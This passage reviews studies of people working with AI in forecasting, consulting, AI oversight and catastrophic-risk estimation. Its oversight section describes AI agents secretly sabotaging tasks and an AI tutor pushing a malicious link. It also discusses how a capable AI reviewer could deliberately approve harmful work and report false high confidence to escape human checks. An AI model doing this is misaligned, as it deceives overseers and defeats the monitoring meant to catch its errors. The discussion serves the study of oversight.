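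### Passing on the answer, checking a guess, or arguing it out

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) included both of the missing comparisons in a small pilot study. The main analysis covered 77 students and other adults from Berkeley, California. They worked in teams of three, and each person entered an individual forecast. Some teams used one of four language models and others used none. Each team answered ten questions from a pool of 30 on Polymarket, a website where people bet money on events. Its prices can serve as forecasts, since a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens should cost about 70 cents when traders think the event is 70% likely.

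Ming multiplied the Brier score by 100, so a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 25. She sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they had used it.

| | People | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| "Automators", who mostly passed on the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| "Validators", who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| "Cyborgs", who went back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
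| AI alone, average of four models | | 5.5 |
| Market price | | 3.5 |

For comparison, a forecaster who gave 80% to every outcome that came true would score 4, and one who gave 62% would score about 14. The Validators scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

The 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.6, barely better than the 14.7 of people without it and far worse than the AI alone. The Cyborgs were the exception, with a lower error than any of the four models. That would make them a case of synergy, although their difference from the models' average narrowly missed statistical significance. Ming writes that the Cyborgs matched or exceeded the market, but their error of 3.8 was slightly larger than the market's 3.5.

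Ming's main claim is that personal traits predict who becomes a Cyborg. Cyborgs scored far higher than other AI users on questionnaires about intellectual humility, curiosity and the ability to take another person's perspective. The idea is plausible, since someone who expects to be wrong has a reason to look for objections, but the evidence for it is weak.

- Nine people are very few, and they came from teams of three. Teammates discussed the same ten questions, so one team that happened to draw easy questions could supply a third of the group.
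- Ming sorted people by how they had worked, after they had finished. She did not assign anyone to a style, so the study cannot show that the style caused the accuracy.
- Among all AI users, perspective-taking was the only trait significantly linked to accuracy, and it accounted for about 10% of the variation. Ming measured about eleven traits, and with that many, chance alone would produce at least one such link more than 40% of the time.
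- She concludes that general reasoning ability did not matter, but the Cyborgs also did much better than other AI users on both tests of it.

The scores also look too uniform. The confidence interval for people without AI implies that their errors had a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points. Each person answered ten questions, so luck alone would normally spread their scores over several points. Ming acknowledges that the spread is low and warns that it inflates some of her effect sizes. It is also unclear why the Automators scored worse (10.4) than even the weakest of the four models (7.1), since people who copied a model should have done about as well as it did.

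In a separate test, Ming gave 30 people a model that asked questions but gave no answers. Nine of them worked like Cyborgs, compared with nine of 42 in the main study, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who would otherwise have copied the AI scored 14.9, no better than people without AI, and users strongly disliked the model. Ming is preparing a larger replication that will fix the categories in advance and, where possible, assign people to a way of working.

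### AI forecasters catch up

Schoenegger and colleagues suggested that people might have less to add as AI improved. They compared forecasting with chess, where a human partner improved a computer's play for about ten years and then stopped helping. When they wrote, AI forecasters still looked weak. In a real 2023 tournament, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than a strategy that used no information.

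The main record of progress since then is ForecastBench, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute that asks AI systems new questions about the future and compares their accuracy with superforecasters'. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead. It cited a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

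It took about nine months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The institute tested whether each leading system's results were compatible with accuracy equal to that of the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind, so none differed significantly from the superforecasters. Such a test can miss a small difference, so the institute describes parity only as likely.

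Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human scores were out of date. Its *Not So Fast* points out that they come from a single session in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The company's superforecasters normally debate in teams and revise their forecasts, which research has found to be more accurate. The AI systems have also answered different questions from the humans, so ForecastBench uses a statistical adjustment for difficulty to compare them. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time and has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

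### Do the models just copy the market?

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and participants see the current price or crowd forecast for each. An AI could therefore score well by repeating that number, without any judgement. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of more than 420,000 forecasts, calculates what a pure copier would score. ForecastBench publishes results as a Brier Index, which is calculated by subtracting the square root of the difficulty-adjusted Brier score from 1 and multiplying by 100. A higher score is better, and always answering 50% gives 50.

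| Market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own basic model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Without the price, the basic runs scored barely better than always answering 50%. Even when given the price, they scored worse than if they had just repeated it. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price. Among so many entries, a few will look good by luck, and once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, no entry was demonstrably better than the price.

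Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters are a fairer test, since other people had singled them out before Dominus's analysis. Each beat the price by more than chance would explain when considered alone. Cassi AI also beat the 72.3 that a system would score by looking up the newer price on the day its forecast was due. The copying objection therefore applies to most AI entries but probably not to the best one. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right". Dominus adds that closeness to the price does not prove copying, because a good forecaster who ignored the market would often agree with it.

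Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI forecast the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. The AI only matched the market, and its written explanation for one forecast cited market trackers as the main basis. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

### Tournaments between people and bots

Live tournaments don't rely on old human scores. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest on the platform Metaculus, for the first time. Other AIs took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winner, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters,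 and its questions cover only about four months.

Metaculus also runs a series called FutureEval, in which a team of its best forecasters, the "Pros", competes with a team of the top ten bots. Metaculus reports that ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions in the spring 2026 round. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros won.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
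|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros led the bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). These figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the result is compatible with a moderate lead for either side, but not with the gaps of 2025. The best individual forecasters were still people, with four of the ten Pros beating every bot.

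Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, reports that top forecasters already use AI to find information and support their own analysis. If the Pros in these contests do the same, the summer result shows no clear difference between AI alone and people assisted by AI. To measure how much AI contributed, the researchers would need a group of Pros who had no AI.

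People also contribute by building the bots. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 builders who had won prizes in a recent AI forecasting competition. Unlike ordinary forecasters, builders decide how a bot should search and reason but leave each forecast to it. One builder attributed their bot's biggest wins to unusually thorough research, such as loading a web page as an image and counting 29 dots on it. Builders often added complexity that brought no benefit, and they tested changes haphazardly. Their judgement therefore still affects the forecasts, but they exercise it before the questions are asked.

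Lower costs will encourage organisations to use the bots. According to the Hindustan Times article, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch, the company whose AI came fifth in the Cup, costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### When many people ask the same few models

The average of several people's forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. If everyone consults the same AI, they may err in the same direction, and their errors would no longer cancel.

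Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect by taking the median forecast of each group. Without the Bitcoin question, the median's error was 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the overconfident assistant. The overconfident assistant thus made individuals more accurate on average but nearly doubled the error of the group median, probably because its own estimates were too high on all six questions and it replaced people's scattered mistakes with a shared one. With the Bitcoin question included, the overconfident group had the most accurate median, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion.

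Using several companies' models may not restore the variety. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Each forecast's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and still 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

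Under a standard formula, the average of *k* equally good forecasters whose errors have correlation *r* is as good as the average of *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) independent forecasters. For three models with a correlation of 0.77, this gives 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2, so asking all three is hardly better than asking one. For three people with a correlation of 0.2, within the range that Spiro cites for human crowds, it gives about 2.1.

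This comparison overstates how alike the models are, because yes-or-no outcomes can produce a high correlation without any shared bias. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 50% will both have an error of +0.5 when the event fails to happen and −0.5 when it does, so their errors have a correlation of exactly 1. Part of the 0.77 may come from such shared ignorance. Averaging the models' forecasts still cannot remove the resulting error, but neither would replacing one of the models with an equally uninformed person.

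The models did share one bias, overestimating how often the answer would be yes by 7 to 14 percentage points. They were older than the systems that now win tournaments, and Spiro asked them for a number without any reasoning. The leading systems gather recent news and often combine several companies' models, so their errors may overlap less.

Spiro then checked whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted. But the models' forecasts were partly right, and once Spiro allowed for the crowd moving towards the truth, the remaining shift towards the models' forecasts was not statistically significant. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured. It also compared forecasts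 from before November 2022 with those from just after the start of February 2023, when probably few people were forecasting with a chatbot, so it shows little about what happens now that forecasters use AI routinely.

Another of Spiro's findings suggests that models may confirm people's mistakes more often than they introduce new ones. On questions resolved before ChatGPT, the crowd and the models tended to overestimate the same topics. On technology questions, both were about 25 percentage points too high. The models presumably learned from the same public writing that had shaped the forecasters' views. The pattern is based on only five topics, and it disappeared in the later set of just 60 questions.

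*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes prompts meant to make an AI's errors differ from people's. With one, the model makes a forecast, predicts whether people will guess too high or too low, and adjusts its forecast in the opposite direction. This can help only if the model can predict people's errors, which is harder if it makes the same ones. A simpler precaution is for analysts to write down their own forecasts before consulting the AI, so that the organisation can average independent forecasts.

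### Management consultants and a task beyond the AI's reach

Forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, but many analysts write recommendations that nobody ever scores. To study these analysts, researchers have to build test cases with known answers.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, conducted in 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. The "frontier" in the title of their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, is the boundary of what the AI does well. It is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it.

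On 18 tasks inside the frontier of GPT-4's abilities, consultants using it finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that raters judged more than 40% better. On another task, chosen to lie just outside that frontier, consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes that changed what the figures meant. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with GPT-4.

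The second result is the more reliable measurement because the task had a correct answer. Ming cites this experiment when warning that fluent prose written with AI can sway raters. But the researchers deliberately chose a task the AI would get wrong, much as the Lahore researchers planted errors in medical advice, so the 19 points measure how far consultants followed a poor answer and don't indicate how often they would get one in their daily work.

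*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a later experiment by mostly the same researchers, studied teamwork rather than solitary tasks. Among 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, one person with AI produced work about as good as that of two people without it. The measure was again rated quality.

The 2023 task is weak evidence of what current models can do, because AI has improved a lot since then. In forecasting, GPT-4 failed to beat a no-information strategy, but by September 2026 an AI had won the Metaculus Cup. A consultant who learned in 2023 which tasks not to give to AI may now be relying on it too little, and would need to retest those tasks with each new model.

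### Intelligence analysts

None of the experiments above recruited intelligence or security analysts, so they are only indirect evidence about that profession. The closest evidence comes from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Schoenegger and colleagues describe SAGE, a system built for the competition that combined people's forecasts of geopolitical events with statistical forecasts and was more accurate than a human-only baseline. They also describe Human Forest, a method in which people chose a set of comparable past events and reviewed how often the outcome had occurred among them. Its users did better than statistical models. Both systems predate language models, so they show that combining human judgment with statistical methods can work in this field, but not how analysts would use a chatbot.

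Analysts' questions also differ from tournament questions. A government, for example, often wants to know what would happen if it imposed sanctions, rather than whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts interviewed for the article in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

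Many strategic questions also concern events years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over such periods, though good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. An analyst may have secret reports that a commercial model has never seen, and so could add information even if the AI reasons better from public sources.

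Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Spiro argues that policymakers should treat shared AI errors in intelligence and finance as a risk to the whole system, and suggests requiring organisations to disclose when they use AI for important forecasts.

Good Judgment has proposed a competition that would more closely resemble an analyst's work. Public and private decision makers would nominate the questions, forecasters would update their answers over different time spans, and an open dashboard would track the most accurate forecasters, human or AI. To measure synergy, the organisers would also have to include analysts who work with a model.

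## People and AI jointly checking the work of AI systems

AI developers constantly have to judge their own systems' work, for example whether an answer is true or whether an assistant tried to deceive a user. They use these judgements to train models and to monitor them after release. The systems produce far more than people can read. A second AI can review all of it but may have the same blind spots as the first. Joint checking is meant to have people review the cases where they are likely to catch something an AI reviewer would miss.

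### How often AI reviewers make the same mistakes

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula used earlier for forecasters, three such judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. Some models may also favour their own output.

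Less capable models make more independent mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. But a vote among six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A weaker but independent judge helps only if someone knows when to believe it, and people who check AI are often weaker, independent judges too.

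### Sending doubtful cases to people

Confidence-based routing accepts the AI's answer when the AI is confident and uses people's answer otherwise. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* drew 1,886 questions from nine existing sets to study it. They covered factual and expert knowledge, reasoning puzzles, long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may have behaved deceptively. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and 420 people recruited through Prolific gave the human answers. The researchers tested routing on 1,586 of the questions, leaving out one set of 300 because the AI got 98.3% of them right.

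1. GPT-5-mini answers each question 20 times and states its confidence each time. Its most common answer counts as its answer, and the average confidence of the runs that gave this answer counts as its confidence.
2. Three people answer the same question and rate their confidence. The majority answer counts as theirs.
3. The researchers set aside 40% of the questions to calibrate the confidence ratings. If the AI was right on only 70% of the questions where it claimed 90% confidence, they replace 90% with 70%. The method they used, isotonic regression, fits a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy that never slopes downwards.
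4. On the same 40%, they try every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keep the one that gives the highest joint accuracy. They do this separately for each kind of question.
5. On the other 952 questions, they use the AI's answer where its calibrated confidence reaches the threshold and the people's answer elsewhere. Two variants also take people's confidence into account.

Routing some questions to people improves on the AI alone only if people are more accurate than the AI on those questions. The gain in overall accuracy is the share of questions sent to people multiplied by the difference in accuracy between people and the AI on them.

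### A gain of four questions

On the 952 test questions, the AI alone scored 68.9%, people 49.9% and the best routing rule 69.3%. The rule's gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone amounts to four more correct answers. The researchers estimate that their statistical test had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, barely more than its 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect.

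People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Someone who always knew which to believe would therefore have scored about 78%, well above the AI, but it is hard to tell when people are right and the AI is wrong. The study's figures imply that the AI was right and people wrong on about 28% of questions. When only one was right, it was the AI about three times in four, so a rule that often used people's answers instead of the AI's would have lost more correct answers than it gained. The rules chosen in step 4 used the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of questions.

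The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to its mistakes. On the three sets of deception transcripts, the chance that the AI was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one was about 0.5, the same as guessing. Calibration cannot fix this, because an AI that is equally confident about every transcript can be perfectly calibrated, if its confidence matches its overall accuracy, without showing which transcripts people should check.

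Even the 8.9% overstates what people knew, because the deception questions had yes-or-no answers and a coin toss would have been right on half of the AI's mistakes. In the hardest set, which asks whether an AI agent secretly sabotaged a task, 71 of 106 transcripts were deceptive. Always answering "suspicious" would have scored about 67%, but on the test questions people scored 42% and the AI 58%.

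### Showing people the AI's two best answers

The researchers then tried to make people more accurate on the questions where the AI was least confident. New groups of participants answered 191 of these with one of two kinds of help, and the researchers scored the 122 in the test set.

With the first kind, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. Their individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question. Participants gained 17.4 points on questions the AI answered correctly and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. They adopted a suggestion in 77% of cases when the AI was right and in 61% when it was wrong.

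So the help mainly led people to accept the AI's correct answers, which does not improve routing. Much of the improvement also disappears when three people vote. Their majority answer was right on 43 of the 122 questions without help and 47 with it, while the AI was right on 46.

AI reviewers that point out possible faults may influence people in a similar way. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), AI judges flagged problems in AI-made video advertisements and human reviewers accepted or rejected each flag. Reviewers accepted 75% of the flags about how the product looked, but only 46% matched the labels people gave without seeing the flags. Reviewers may have accepted false alarms, or the flags may have shown them real faults that people miss on their own.

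### Splitting a question into parts

With the second kind of help, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them. Participants had to answer the smaller questions on which the model's confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. The model then combined the answers into a final one. The table shows how many majority answers were right.

| Kind of question | Questions | People unaided | AI alone | People shown two answers | Question split into parts |
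|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts found by web search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Very hard exam questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 43 | 46 | 47 | 36 |

Splitting tasks into parts helped most clearly with factual questions that require several look-ups, because people could search for each fact in turn. It also seemed to help with the long stories, but people answered only 0.5% of those parts, so the score of 10 is essentially the AI's own.

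On deception, the method scored 0 out of 17, which is unlikely to be bad luck even with so few cases. The model broke down the topic of the conversation instead of the question it was supposed to answer. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while talking about gardening, and the model produced ten questions about gardening and none about the tutor's behaviour. On the science questions, the model sometimes answered every part confidently but wrongly, so it sent nothing to people.

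### A gain on fact-checking

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had found a clearer gain at Google DeepMind. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid ratings that agreed. People rated the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower.

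| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of unaided people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Routing to unaided people | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Routing to people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The AI was better overall, but people were almost 11 points better on the sentences it was unsure about. Those sentences made up 14.6% of the total, so routing them to people gained about 1.6 points. Both routing results are cases of synergy.

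As with doctors, people did best with material they could check for themselves. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help, from search results alone to the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence. Participants who saw the reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right and significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Only one form, which showed search results and quotations with no conclusion, helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. With it, individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and was about the same where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

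Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may come from practice, because the first figure came from the first round and the second from a round open to people who had taken part before. In a later round, the accuracy of unaided individuals had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and routing to unaided people reached 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

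### Why the two studies differ

Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which makes the result look better. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because routing beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 74%. The more important difference between the studies is how people compared with the AI. People were 7 points behind it in the fact-checking study and 19 points behind on the nine question sets. On the items where the AI was least certain, they were well ahead in the fact-checking study and slightly behind on the question sets (43 against 46 of the 122).

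The results agree better when the tasks are similar. On the web-search questions in the larger set, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain that Jain and colleagues found, although here it amounts to three questions. Few members of the public can check graduate-level chemistry the way they can check a fact with a search engine.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 3,957 items. Across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and kind of help, the best routing rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points worse than the AI alone or people alone, whichever was better.

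AI help again weakened people's independent judgement. People who chose among three possible answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6% of the items Sonnet had got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unaided people. Splitting questions into parts with Gemini had a similar effect. Unaided people scored 89.7% at recognising detailed unsafe plans for a household robot, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for people given the two kinds of help. The researchers did not randomly assign participants, so differences between the groups may account for part of these gaps.

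### Who did the checking

All three studies used paid members of the public, so they provide little evidence about experts. In the first study, participants could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Some "unaided" answers may therefore have come partly from a chatbot, which would make people's mistakes more like the AI's. GPT-5-mini is also a small model by the standards of late 2026.

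*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI agents. The teams did better than either did alone, even though the agents' confidence was almost useless for deciding who was right when they disagreed. However, the organisers had commissioned questions that were hard for both sides and drew on their different strengths, and a developer cannot choose an AI's mistakes in this way.

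In practice, reviewers must also work out what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people gave tasks to a coding agent whose work contained a hidden defect. In 23 of 71 cases, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or telling the agent to check its work. These checks could miss the defect. Test questions that point to a particular sentence or transcript don't measure whether reviewers can work out what to check.

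### Whether better AI leaves people less to add

People can correct an AI only where it is wrong, so the share of items they correct cannot exceed its error rate. In the follow-up study, three models of different ability judged nearly the same items, so their results can be compared directly. The first figure in each table cell is the AI's accuracy. The second, calculated from the study's results, is the share of items on which the AI was wrong and unaided people were right.

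| Task | Qwen 3.5 9B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 7.9% / 73.8% | 81.2% / 10.0% | 89.2% / 4.1% |
| Unsafe robot tasks | 76.9% / 13.9% | 78.3% / 10.0% | 83.6% / 6.8% |
| Spotting sabotage | 63.8% / 20.0% | 68.9% / 16.0% | 71.7% / 12.3% |

In seven of the eight tasks, people could add less when the model was more accurate. The mistakes that remained were often harder for people to catch, too. On factual questions, people were right on 80% of Qwen's errors, 53% of Sonnet's and 38% of Gemini's. Access to web search probably explains much of Qwen's deficit there, but giving an AI reviewer a search engine still reduces people's contribution.

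The 8.9% for GPT-5-mini and the 12.7% for Sonnet in the follow-up don't show that people's contribution is growing, because the follow-up used different questions and left out any set on which a screening model scored 70% or more. The excluded sets included tests for hidden flaws in code, which AI had nearly mastered.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, people count evidence twice when the AI has used it too, as the radiologists did. If AI keeps improving while people use it no better, the AI alone eventually outperforms a person working with it. The pair stays ahead for longer when the two draw on different information, and for longer still if people learn to use the AI well.

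People may also remain useful for other reasons. Developers keep giving AI harder work, so its error rate on the work that needs checking may not fall, though that work will be harder for people to judge too. And if leading models increasingly make the same mistakes, a person may be a better second reviewer than another model, even if the person is less accurate. In the follow-up, people corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight tasks, although Gemini was more accurate overall. Some of these corrections could prevent harm. In one group of robot tasks, people rejected 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and accepted two that Sonnet rejected.

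Jain and colleagues argue that people will always be better judges than AI of what people want. This is true of people judging their own wishes, but less clearly true of a stranger paid to guess them. When one of the follow-up's tasks was to predict which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, Sonnet was right 53.4% of the time and people 46.1%. Neither saw the earlier conversation, which may have affected the results.

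Their argument from trust is stronger. A capable AI reviewer might deliberately approve harmful work, and good scores on test questions would not rule this out. Confidence-based routing offers little protection, because the AI could keep people from seeing a judgement by reporting high confidence in it. Developers could have people check a random sample of confident judgements too, as Nash and colleagues suggest for chest X-rays that software has cleared. This would take more work and would catch few mistakes if mistakes were rare, but the AI could not choose which of its confident judgements people checked.

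Random checks still depend on people recognising a bad answer. Jain and colleagues expect reliable answers for testing people and AI to become harder to collect as AI improves, and think some fields, such as moral reasoning, may already lack them. Without such answers, developers could see that people and an AI disagree but could not measure which was right more often.

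## Estimating global catastrophic risks with people and AI

Researchers could check estimates against events in most of the cases so far, but they can rarely do this for global catastrophic risks. Governments still need estimates of these risks to decide, for instance, how much to spend on preventing pandemics or whether to restrict an AI system, so researchers collect them from people and, increasingly, from language models.

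### What people estimate without AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. From June to October they estimated probabilities, explained their estimates to one another and could revise them. The institute offered money for persuading others. The median estimates come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

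| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and four months of discussion hardly changed either side's forecasts. Impartial forecasters should have moved closer together after learning that well-informed people disagreed with them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for support for what they already believed, which is easier when no result can prove them wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

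Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary reasons. They had argued through written comments, and one recalled that most teammates were anonymous and that replies sometimes took more than a week.

The figures also depend on who took part and how the institute put the question. Commenters citing the full report noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays particular attention to these risks. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of this effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among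 the tournament's participants.

Researchers have since checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what happened. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four tests, the superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved, and the experts had given 24.6%. The experts may have done better here because they expected fast progress in general. For example, they forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Accuracy on the 38 questions was unrelated to people's estimates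 of long-term risk, so it does not show which group is right about 2100.

### Later surveys of biological and AI risk

The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

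Most of the experts expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the researchers published. The timing was the only part of the experts' forecast that anyone could check quickly. Their 1.5% estimate could still be sound, and if it is, the higher risk may already apply.

The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a smaller exercise with 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

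In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

In this survey, a catastrophe could be a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, and single hurricanes have caused losses that large. The risks also overlap. If they were independent, 18 risks of 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. If they all led to the same few events, the chance could be little more than 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues say the percentages summarise experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

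### Why nobody can score these estimates

Scoring such forecasts runs into a problem of arithmetic. Suppose an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *f*. The expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

A forecaster who knew the true probability *p* would still have an average Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), and forecasting *f* instead adds only (*f* − *p*)². If the true chance is 1% and the forecaster says 0.1%, this tenfold error adds an average of 0.009², or 0.000081, per question.

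On a single question about a rare event, luck affects a forecaster's score far more than accuracy does. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening, and one forecaster correctly says 1% while another says 0.1%. If the event happens, the second forecaster's Brier score is 0.0179 worse than the first's. If it doesn't, the second forecaster's score is 0.0001 better. The less accurate forecaster therefore has a 99% chance of getting the better score.

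To see through the luck, researchers would have to average over many questions. The gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of 2 × |*f* − *p*| × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about 0.0018 here, or 22 times the average gap. Averaging over *n* independent questions divides this by √*n*. By the usual standard, the average gap should be at least twice its standard error, which requires

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / (*f* − *p*)²

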